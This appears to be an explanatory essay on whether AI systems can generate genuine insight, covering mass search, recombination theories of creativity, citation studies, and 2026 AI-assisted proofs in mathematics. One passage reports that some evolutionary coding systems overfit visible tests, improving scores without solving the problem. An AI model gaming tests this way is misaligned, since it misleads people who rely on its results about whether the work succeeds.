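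Both people and AI systems have contributed to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters that people developed in the contest in 2024, cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Two contributions from AI systems cut the contest's training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

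The apple-picking model describes this pattern well, but it cannot show that insights are the apples out of reach. Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever is easy for the agent, so only experience can show how far agents can reach. Their reach also grows with each generation of AI models. If the apples that agents pick help build the next generation, progress can sustain itself without people, as long as enough apples hang just above the agents' current reach.

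### Repeated ideas

More attempts are useful only if they produce different ideas. Suppose there are K ideas that a model is equally likely to propose. The chance that N attempts all miss a particular idea is (1 − 1/K)^N, so the expected number of different ideas is

K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N) ≈ K·(1 − e^(−N/K)).

With K = 10,000, the first 10,000 attempts produce about 6,300 different ideas, and another 90,000 attempts add only about 3,700 more. If the ideas' values follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the value of the best idea by about 1.36, whereas independent draws would multiply it by 4.6. Real models propose some ideas far more often than others, so they repeat themselves sooner.

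Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, looked for repetition in 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew during the search in 118 of the runs. A deleted line can return as part of a new program, so this doesn't mean 30% of the attempts were repeats.

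Counting different programs would also overstate the number of different ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 cases in which a search had found a new best program and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the typical new program scored 76% as high as the original.

Much of the later search was a slow way to tune numbers. For the mathematical tasks, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard method and 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program the full run had found. Changes to a program's structure were more likely than other changes to raise its score, but the systems spent more of their effort on tuning.

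### Recognising the winner

A search also has to identify its best result, and a noisy test makes this much harder. Suppose the true values of ideas follow a normal distribution and the test adds random errors with the same spread. The top-scoring idea out of 10,000 is then, on average, only 2.7 standard deviations better than the average idea, because half of its apparent lead is luck. A perfect test would give an equally good result from fewer than 200 ideas.

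Repeating a test on the leading candidates reduces random error but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored four systems' programs for competitive programming problems on hidden tests, which the search had not used. Two of the systems each overfit on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs got better at the visible tests without getting better at the problem. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had improved.

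In AI research, cost is often the bigger obstacle. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computation for each candidate, and it saves money by testing candidates on small, easy cases first and dropping the candidates that do badly. But this procedure could discard a method that helps mainly at large scale, as the transformer does. Testing every idea at large scale would avoid that problem, but if an informative training run costs $1 million, testing 10,000 ideas costs $10 billion.

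Researchers can compromise by training each candidate at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. This is much cheaper, but the choice of winner then depends on the extrapolation. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have more trouble improving pre-training than prompts, partly because testing whether a change to pre-training will work at scale is expensive.

### What public records show

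If mass search were already a good substitute for insight, progress on well-known optimisation problems should have sped up. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note from METR, found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running records, including the nanoGPT contest, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical limit on how fast large matrices can be multiplied.

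AI systems had made five of the credited contributions to nanoGPT, and these accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. In a contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a system from Hiverge cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. METR judged that neither of the two recent AI results in that contest was outstandingly large by historical standards, and the organisers had not accepted the second.

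Two of the records provide little evidence about 2026. The record for a text-compression prize had not changed since October 2023, and the one for a commercial optimisation program changes only once a year. METR still found the overall result puzzling, because one AI system had improved on the best known solution to each of the five optimisation problems its developers tried in January.

Security research looks very different. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. METR suggests that people may have spent more on this kind of search or that models may be better at it.

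Part of the difference may also come from which results count. Every new vulnerability counts, so ten times as many attempts can find nearly ten times as many until few are left. In an optimisation contest only the best result counts, and ten times as many independent attempts yield only two or three new records. Mass search should therefore do better at problems where many separate finds each count than at finding one exceptional idea. METR said it hoped to publish a follow-up relating its findings to apple-picking and other theories of discovery, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

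METR also warned that public records may miss the most important finds, because AI companies have good reason to keep improvements to their methods secret. At least one company also limits how much its public models can help develop frontier language models, which would hold back outsiders' results. The later report that Anthropic's pace had doubled fits this explanation, but the company could have sped up for reasons other than mass search.

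## New ideas as combinations of old ones

Many accounts of creativity hold that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, ink and paper with a press like the ones winemakers used, and the transformer combined attention with components already used in other networks. If insight is mostly recombination, it may not need a special kind of thinking, which would count against premise 2. Language models should also be good at recombination, because their training text covers nearly every field.

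Breadth helps disproportionately because the number of pairs of ideas someone can form grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas they know. Someone who knows a tenth of the ideas in science can form only about a hundredth of the possible pairs. Ten specialists who each know a different tenth, working separately, can form about a tenth of the pairs, because no single specialist knows both ideas in the rest. A model that knows all the ideas could form every pair, though it would still have to find the few useful ones.

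### More combinations than anyone can test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, bases a theory of economic growth on the combination of old ideas into new ones. He compares research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each successful cross can be used in further crosses, so the number of possible combinations grows faster and faster.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article that explains the theory, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas. A set of n ideas makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 untested pairs, which add another 61. A few rounds later there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and one round after that there are 153 million. If each test cost $1 million, that last round would cost about seven times US GDP in 2020.

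Once there are more combinations than people can test, the pace of progress depends on how many they can test, and extra ideas to combine make little difference. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones. Language models' breadth adds to a supply of combinations that is already too large to use, so they also need a quick, easy way to tell which combinations are worth testing. Jones's theory of growth also assumes that researchers can discard most combinations immediately.

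The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the article quotes, thought his own mind did most of this sorting unconsciously. Useless combinations hardly ever occurred to him. He compared himself to an examiner who questions only the candidates who have passed an earlier exam. If he was right, much of the process behind an insight is unconscious, and even the person who has the insight cannot describe that part.

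### Combining, exploring and transforming

Not everyone thinks combination is the only source of new ideas. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity and illustrates them with examples from science and art.

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump.
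- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. It finds things that the rules of the style allow but nobody has tried.
- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules, which makes new ideas possible. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have arrived at benzene's structure by trying more strings. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string closed into a ring.

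In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that one's way of thinking had ruled out. She believes such moments are rare even in great careers, and that Francis Crick and James Watson, who worked out the structure of DNA, spent most of their time exploring. She acknowledges that exploring and transforming overlap, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before.

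In 2009 Boden thought that combination was the easiest of the three kinds of creativity for people and the hardest for AI. A program could combine stored concepts endlessly, but it lacked the knowledge of the world needed to pick out the interesting results. One of the best programs of the time, JAPE, generated riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." It used a network of about 30,000 entries, to which its programmer had added spellings and sounds. Language models have removed much of this obstacle, because they have learned a vast number of associations from text. It is less clear that they have learned to screen out unpromising combinations, which Poincaré compared to a first exam.

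### Unusual combinations and later citations

Several studies have tested whether unusual combinations lead to important work. The best known, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), analysed 17.9 million papers from all fields, treating the journals in each paper's reference list as a sign of the knowledge it combined.

1. They paired up the references in each paper and noted which two journals each pair came from. The 15,613 journals in the data could form about 122 million pairs.
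2. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared in a given year.
3. A computer program then swapped citations between papers at random. Every paper kept the same number of references and citations, and the same spread of them over time. The shuffled data showed how often each pair would appear by chance.
4. They gave each pair a score, z = (actual count − average count in the shuffled data) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict (z = 21.55) and with *Life Sciences* far less often (z = −17.67).
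5. For each paper, they recorded the median score of its pairs and the score at the 10th percentile. The median shows how conventional the paper was overall, and the 10th percentile describes its more unusual pairs.
6. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the top 5% for citations after eight years.

The table gives the share of hits among papers from 1990 to 2000. Papers are "more conventional" if their median score was in the upper half of all medians, and "with unusual pairs" if their 10th-percentile score was below zero.

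| | Without unusual pairs | With unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 5.82% | 9.11% |
| Less conventional overall | 2.05% | 5.33% |

Papers that added a few unusual pairs to a conventional base were nearly twice as likely to be hits as the average paper. The pattern held in other decades and in separate analyses of 243 fields. Even the "less conventional" papers were mostly quite ordinary, since fewer than 3% of papers in the 1990s had a median score below zero. The typical successful paper seems to draw mostly on its own field and a little on others.

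This result modestly supports the recombination view. About 91% of papers with the best mix were not hits, and one paper in twenty is a hit by definition, so the result concerns good papers much more than breakthroughs.

Other studies suggest that unusual combinations are riskier. According to Lee Fleming's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (2001), inventors who experiment with unfamiliar components and combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but the usefulness varies more. This greater variation can help in a search for one exceptional idea. Suppose the value of familiar combinations follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar ones have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The unfamiliar ones are then about seven times as likely to be worth more than 3.

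Novel papers can also take years to become highly cited. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) measured a paper's novelty by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair got more weight if other papers had rarely cited the two journals alongside the same third journals. Of the papers published in 2001, 89% had no new pairs. The most novel papers were more likely than others to end up in the top 1% for citations, but less likely to be there in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

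Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a tissue-slicing machine inside an electron microscope. Both devices already existed. The microscope scanned the surface of a block of tissue, the machine shaved off a thin slice, and the microscope scanned the next layer. This automatically produced series of images sharp enough for researchers to trace the thinnest nerve fibres, which helped revive the project of mapping the brain's connections. Of the 171 pairs of journals in the paper's references, nine had never been cited together before. The paper did not reach the top 1% of most-cited papers in biology until 2012.

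In 2023, Feng Shi and James Evans examined tens of millions of papers and patents with a model that predicted which topics and journals researchers would combine. Work with combinations that the model had rated improbable was more likely to be highly cited. Such work came most often from outsiders, scientists in one field who published a solution for readers in a distant one. A language model is in some ways an outsider with knowledge of every field, but Shi and Evans studied people, who had a working knowledge of their own field.

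### What the citations leave open

*New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) tested both measures of novelty on 230,854 physics papers. Uzzi's measure was closely related to standard measures of how many disciplines a paper draws on, so it could not separate novelty from interdisciplinarity. Wang's measure mainly reflected the structure of the citation network and was poor at distinguishing novel papers from others. The two measures picked out different papers as novel, and both missed some that had led to Nobel Prizes.

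One reason is that a breakthrough can come from a single field. Fontana and colleagues give the example of giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field, whose discoverers won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics. Another reason is that the measures record which pieces of knowledge a paper combines but not how it combines them. Two papers with the same references can differ, just as butane and isobutane are both made of four carbon and ten hydrogen atoms but have different properties because the atoms are arranged differently.

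Even a perfect measure of novelty would not show why novel papers get more citations. A paper that draws on two fields has two groups of potential readers, so it may gain citations without being better. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were more likely to be highly cited in other fields but not in their own, which fits this explanation. Researchers who know two fields well may also be unusually able, and might have written influential papers anyway.

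Reference lists are also poor evidence of how researchers arrived at their ideas. Uzzi and his co-authors mention that Isaac Newton used accepted geometry to present his laws of gravitation, although he had developed them with the help of his new calculus. Researchers may therefore cite conventional work partly to make a strange idea acceptable.

These results are hard to apply to AI mainly because the data contain only combinations that someone chose to pursue and a journal agreed to publish. Nobody recorded the ones that researchers dismissed in a few seconds, so we can't infer that a model would do well by adding a random distant idea to an ordinary project.

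### The challenge of early 2025

By early 2025, language models had absorbed more text than any person could read. Dwarkesh Patel asked why, despite knowing so much, no model had made a major breakthrough or reached an unexpected insight. The AI researcher Cole Wyeth went further, writing that models had "made precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science" and had proved no theorem that anyone cared about. Demski quoted this passage when he asked for counterexamples.

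The replies offered candidates, but each was open to doubt. Demski himself repeated a rumour that a chemist's failed synthesis worked after a model suggested a change the chemist could not find anywhere online. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, had found a better solution to a recognised problem in combinatorics, but only after generating millions of programs. A Google system had proposed a hypothesis that matched a team's unpublished result, but the team had already published a related finding and given it to the system.

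One participant objected to how people were assigning credit. Mathematicians often think of several half-formed ideas, reject most of them and develop the rest. If a model proposes the ideas and a person filters them, the two have produced the insight together. To observers who give the person all the credit until a model can do every step, models will appear to make no progress for years and then improve suddenly.

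Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* gave two possible reasons for the lack of breakthroughs. The first was that a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it cannot learn from its own thoughts. As a comparison, Gwern knew of no major discovery by a person with a form of amnesia that prevents new memories. The second was that models have no equivalent of daydreaming. A person's brain stays active when it has no task, and people sometimes connect ideas they learned years apart while in the shower or on a walk. A chatbot runs only while it is answering a question.

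The essay proposes a background process to fill this gap. A program repeatedly picks two stored facts at random and prompts a model to find a connection that is not obvious. A second prompt has a model score each connection for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program stores the best results so that later rounds can build on them. The process relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to invent.

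A store of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, and nearly all of them would be useless. Gwern guessed from the human case that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but also suggested a factor of about 100 in the same passage. Neither figure is a measurement. Few customers would pay so much for an occasional insight, so Gwern expected AI companies to run the process themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

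The proposal automates generating combinations, which Weitzman's theory suggests is the easier part. Its success would depend on the quality of the judgements the second prompt produces. The essay says a long search might find ideas that the scoring model mistakenly rates highly, in which case someone else would have to check them.

In the 2025 discussion, Wyeth said that proving any open conjecture would count as an insight, provided nobody had constructed it for the purpose. By that standard, the claim of zero insights is no longer true. In May 2026 a model settled one of the best-known open problems in geometry, and models have since settled other mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

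### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so from any point of a large grid there are 16 steps of length √65 to other points, such as 8 across and 1 up or 4 across and 7 up. If the grid is scaled down so that these steps have length 1, nearly every point has 16 partners at distance 1, which gives about 8n pairs for n points. Larger grids allow lengths with more steps, but the number of steps increases slowly. The number of pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the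 exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. The company had given a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose reasoning model that had no special system for searching through proof strategies. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, present a simplified proof and comment on it in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

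The proof begins by treating the point a across and b up in Erdős's grid as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system, 5 factorises as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a step of length √65, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime that factorises this way doubles the number of steps.

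The model replaced this system with a sequence of larger ones, called number fields, in which a single prime can split into many pairs of factors. If it splits into f pairs, the number of possible steps grows exponentially with f, and so does the number of points. Suppose there are Aᶠ points and each has about Bᶠ partners. Since n = Aᶠ, the number of pairs grows roughly as

n^(1 + ln B / ln A),

and the exponent stays above 1 as long as B does. With A = 1,000 and B = 1.1, for example, it would be about 1.014. By coincidence, this is the exponent that the number theorist Will Sawin later obtained by improving the proof.

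In many sequences of number fields, B would not stay above 1, because the fields become complicated so quickly that they cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, sequences in which the added complexity stays limited. The points of each field have many coordinates, and the last step keeps only one complex coordinate of each point, which places the points in a plane.

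Most of these parts were already in the literature.

| Part of the proof | Where it came from | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| The grid | Discrete geometry (Erdős, 1946) | The best previous arrangement of points |
| An argument that finds many steps of the same length | Number theory (Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007) | Studying how factorisation fails to be unique in number fields |
| Infinite class field towers | Number theory (Golod and Shafarevich, 1964) | Error-correcting codes and the packing of spheres |
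| Control over how primes split in a tower | Number theory (Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021) | Further results about number fields |

### What was new in the proof

The companion paper identifies two results as the key novelty. One turns a suitable number field into an arrangement of points, and the other shows that the field contains enough steps. It also singles out the decision to let the size of the fields grow without limit.

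The proof depended on how the two subjects were combined. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of limited size and made no progress. Sawin explains why that path is discouraging. The natural approach is to fix one number field and take more and more points from it, but this gives Erdős's old result whichever field one chooses, with no sign that a different field would help. The model instead kept the size of the points bounded and varied the field.

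Several of the mathematicians thought that persistence and breadth explained much of the success. According to Thomas Bloom, a person would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove what Erdős believed, confidence that other number fields were worth trying, and enough knowledge of class field theory. Few people met all four conditions. Arul Shankar said the model's recorded reasoning moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly in search of a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that a group with the nine authors' expertise could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

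Timothy Gowers suggested judging a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the first two hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. With Sawin's help, he added a third, to try larger and larger number fields while limiting the size of the primes. More hints might be needed, but he guessed that the whole list would be fairly short. Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem brought unexpected tools into geometry, and Gowers expected its list to be much longer.

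Gowers called this speculation, and his colleagues rated the proof's originality differently. Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Tsimerman warned that any finished proof is easy to call obvious. Bloom thought mathematicians had learned something about geometry from it, since number theory was more relevant than they had suspected, but he noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Gowers still would have recommended the paper to a leading mathematics journal without hesitation.

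The case is strong evidence that a model can find a valuable combination that specialists missed for decades, and do so without Gwern's background process. It is weak evidence of how often models succeed because, as Wood points out, a single published proof does not show how many attempts failed. It also does not test part of Gwern's argument. Daydreaming was supposed to produce answers to questions that nobody had thought of, and this model, though it searched widely for connections, was answering a question that people had already asked.

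### Concepts that are not among the parts

Whether all new ideas are combinations of old ones depends on what counts as a part. If words count as parts, every theory is a combination, but that doesn't explain where theories come from. The claim is informative only if the parts must be ideas that people already had, and some discoveries fit that version badly.

In the 19th century, Rudolf Clausius divided the heat that flows into a body by its temperature and arrived at the concept of entropy, a quantity that never decreases in an isolated system. Physicists already knew about heat, temperature and division. A program could have produced the same ratio along with thousands of others, but nothing in the parts shows that this is the one that deserves a name. Kekulé's ring can also be described as a combination, in this case of a carbon chain and a closed loop. Every chemist already knew what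 a loop was, and the hard step was to give up the assumption that ruled out a closed chain.

People often come to doubt an assumption because something doesn't fit it, and noticing that may take close knowledge of one subject. *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, a study of patents, argues that combining distant ideas can be counterproductive when inventors need to search a narrow area for anomalies. An AI system that always looks for links between fields could miss a small discrepancy within one of them.

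Early programs for scientific discovery relied on people to decide what to look for. From the 1970s onwards, a family of programs called BACON rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the measurements scientists had used. The programmers had told them to look for mathematical relationships and to try simple ones first. Boden suggests that the greater achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics could describe physical events at all. Scaling laws involved a smaller step of the same kind. Researchers already had measurements of error and computation and knew how to fit a power law, but someone had to suspect that a simple formula related error to computation.

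## Choosing problems and solving them

Problem-finding means noticing, framing and choosing a question, rather than answering one already posed. Premise 3 holds that strength at well-specified work is little evidence of insight. People who accept it can acknowledge every theorem that models have proved and still reply that people asked the questions. Mathematics in 2026 is the best test of this reply, because models answered some of the field's most famous questions within a few months.

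### What separates finding from solving

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described their classic study of problem-finding in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They distinguished presented problems, which someone else has stated, from discovered problems, which a person has to formulate before trying to solve them. Thirty-one male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago each chose some of the 27 objects on one table, arranged them on another and drew them. Nobody told the students what to show in their drawings, so each had to set his own problem.

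Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely he examined them and how unusual his choices were. Experts then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more before drawing received higher ratings for originality, but exploration was less strongly linked to ratings for craftsmanship. About seven years later, the students who had explored more were also somewhat more successful as artists, though many of the group had given up art. Finding a problem and executing a solution therefore seem to be partly separate skills in people. But the sample was small, and the students who explored most may have cared more about art.

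Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, made a related distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). A problem is well structured if there is a definite test for a solution, the solver can describe the possible steps in advance, and the search takes a practical amount of computation. Other problems are ill structured, such as designing a house, where an architect starts with a client's vague wishes and no list of all possible houses. Once she has chosen a general layout, she faces narrower problems that are each fairly well structured, such as supporting the roof and heating the rooms.

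Simon concluded that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that a program could handle ill-structured problems with ordinary methods by turning them into well-structured ones piece by piece. If he was right, much of problem-finding takes the same abilities as problem-solving, which counts against premise 3. But he argued this mainly from examples, and in the architect example the client had already set the general task by asking for a house.

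An open mathematical conjecture meets Simon's first condition but not his second. A proof is either correct or not, but nobody can list the possible steps in advance, because the proof may need concepts that don't exist yet.

### Cases near the boundary

For centuries, mathematicians looked for a formula, like the quadratic formula, that would solve equations of the fifth degree. In 1824 Niels Abel proved that no such general formula exists. A few years later, Évariste Galois worked out which equations can be solved by a formula of this kind by studying the symmetries of their solutions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. Galois's insight opened a new field even though he was working on a question that others had posed.

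*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a test that the number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed for this kind of invention. A theorem prover would have to prove or disprove the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. Srinivasa Ramanujan posed the conjecture in 1916, and Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s with geometry that other mathematicians had spent decades building. To pass, a system would have to invent that geometry or something equally powerful. The task would still be well specified, because its goal is fixed in advance, but few people would call the work incremental.

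Choosing a problem can also be routine. A doctoral student who extends a theorem from three dimensions to four may be the first to ask that question, but almost anyone in the field could have thought of it.

A question that looks fully stated can still need work to make it precise. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of Paul Erdős, and by August 2025 he had catalogued nearly 1,000. Erdős sometimes stated a problem unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). When a model solves such a problem, part of the credit for the question belongs to the person who made it precise.

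A model can also end up answering a question nobody gave it. In August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis then. Anthropic described the improvement as an unintended by-product of the request. The model had itself chosen a worthwhile target, but a modest one, because mathematicians already had a bound to improve.

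### Five answers to old questions

| Question | Where it came from | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Ott-Heinrich Keller, 1939 | False in three or more dimensions (July) |
| Is every group sofic? | Work by Mikhail Gromov, 1999 | No (August) |
| Local smoothing conjecture | Christopher Sogge, 1991 | True (October) |
| Does VP equal VNP? | Leslie Valiant, late 1970s | No (November) |
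| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | True (November) |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, other polynomials can reverse it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Checking a counterexample involves calculating the stretching factor and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.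 *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) suggests that the model combined an intuition learned in training with extensive computation.

A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. In early August, OpenAI announced the first known group that is not sofic, along with solutions to nine other major problems. Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that, judging from talks he had heard, whether every group is sofic was one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

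The local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October and the next day put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the result, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle.

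Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. A matrix's determinant and its permanent add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method that uses only polynomially many additions and multiplications can calculate every permanent.

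The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero, and it puts tight limits on how many prime numbers there are of a given size. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Claude proved it in 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his checks, one of which used a second, independently written checking program.

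### How much help the models had

People had posed all five questions between 27 and 167 years earlier. Human help with the answers varied. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him.

Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, writes that a model can now solve some difficult problems from a single prompt, including ones she had tried to solve herself. The prompt states the problem, perhaps with two results to build on, and includes instructions to keep trying and check the work. She adds that this doesn't work for every problem, but it has worked for some real ones.

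For many results, outsiders can't tell how much help the model had. Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the human assistance and the computation. He points to First Proof as a better-controlled test. Mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The test used models that were publicly available in late May, before any of the five results above.

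First Proof makes it hard to argue that models only retrieve solutions. It cannot show that models would have thought of the ten problems, because the contributors had already judged each question worth asking and found that it could be answered. Someone working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it can be answered, and someone looking for a new question also doesn't know whether it will be worth asking.

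### What kind of mathematics models do well

In August Gowers noticed that models' most famous results were nearly all examples or counterexamples, including those on the Jacobian conjecture, the non-sofic group and the unit distance problem. He doubted that this was explained by the logical form of the questions, which ask whether something exists. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, this is also a claim that something exists, namely a number beyond which the rule always holds, but nobody would call the theorem an example.

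Gowers looked at how mathematicians find examples. They can try standard ones, pick an object at random and show that it probably works, or build an object step by step to meet a long list of easy conditions. These methods should suit models, which know all the standard techniques and can make many failed attempts. Other methods depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. For example, a mathematician may try to prove the opposite of what she wants and learn from where the proof fails, or repeatedly correct a wrong guess.

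Gowers calls this judgement a "nose", and it is a form of research taste. Its value grows quickly with the length of the proof. Suppose a proof takes d steps, with ten plausible options at each, and a mathematician can dismiss eight of the ten at a glance. She has 2ᵈ paths to explore, while a search without judgement has 10ᵈ, or 5ᵈ times as many. A computer that explores a million times as many paths as she does can make up for its lack of judgement in proofs of up to eight steps. For a 20-step proof, it would have to explore about 95 trillion times as many.

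After talking with GPT-5.6 Pro, Gowers had the impression that it did not yet have a human's nose for which directions to pursue. It often proposed approaches that sounded promising at first but not once he had thought about them. It also reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, which was encouraging at first, but not after five such reductions had led to no progress. Gowers saw two reasons why models might be slow to improve at this. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training text contains few examples of good and bad directions, and a system that can search so fast has less need to choose carefully.

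He also reported that experts were often amazed at first that a model had solved a problem, but then realised that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. Hindsight can bias such judgements, but they fit what his colleagues said about the unit distance proof.

Gowers expected his account to become outdated quickly, and part of it has. Three of the five results came after he wrote, and all three are proofs of general statements, so models' strength extends well beyond examples. His explanation is harder to test, because a long proof may reflect good judgement about which path to follow or a huge number of attempts, and the finished text doesn't show which. He suggested giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that developers had partly shielded from the mathematical literature, to see what the solved problems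 had in common.

Gowers said he would be convinced if a model produced a proof that surprised him as much as a 2016 result on the cap-set problem, which is to find how many points one can choose in a certain high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Mathematicians found a far better bound on that number, using a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and a flurry of work followed as others learned what the method could do. He thought a model would probably produce such a proof quite soon.

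### Whether the proofs contain reusable ideas

An insight opens a line of research, so the best sign that a proof contains one is that other people go on to use it. As of early December 2026, most of these results are too recent to judge by that standard.

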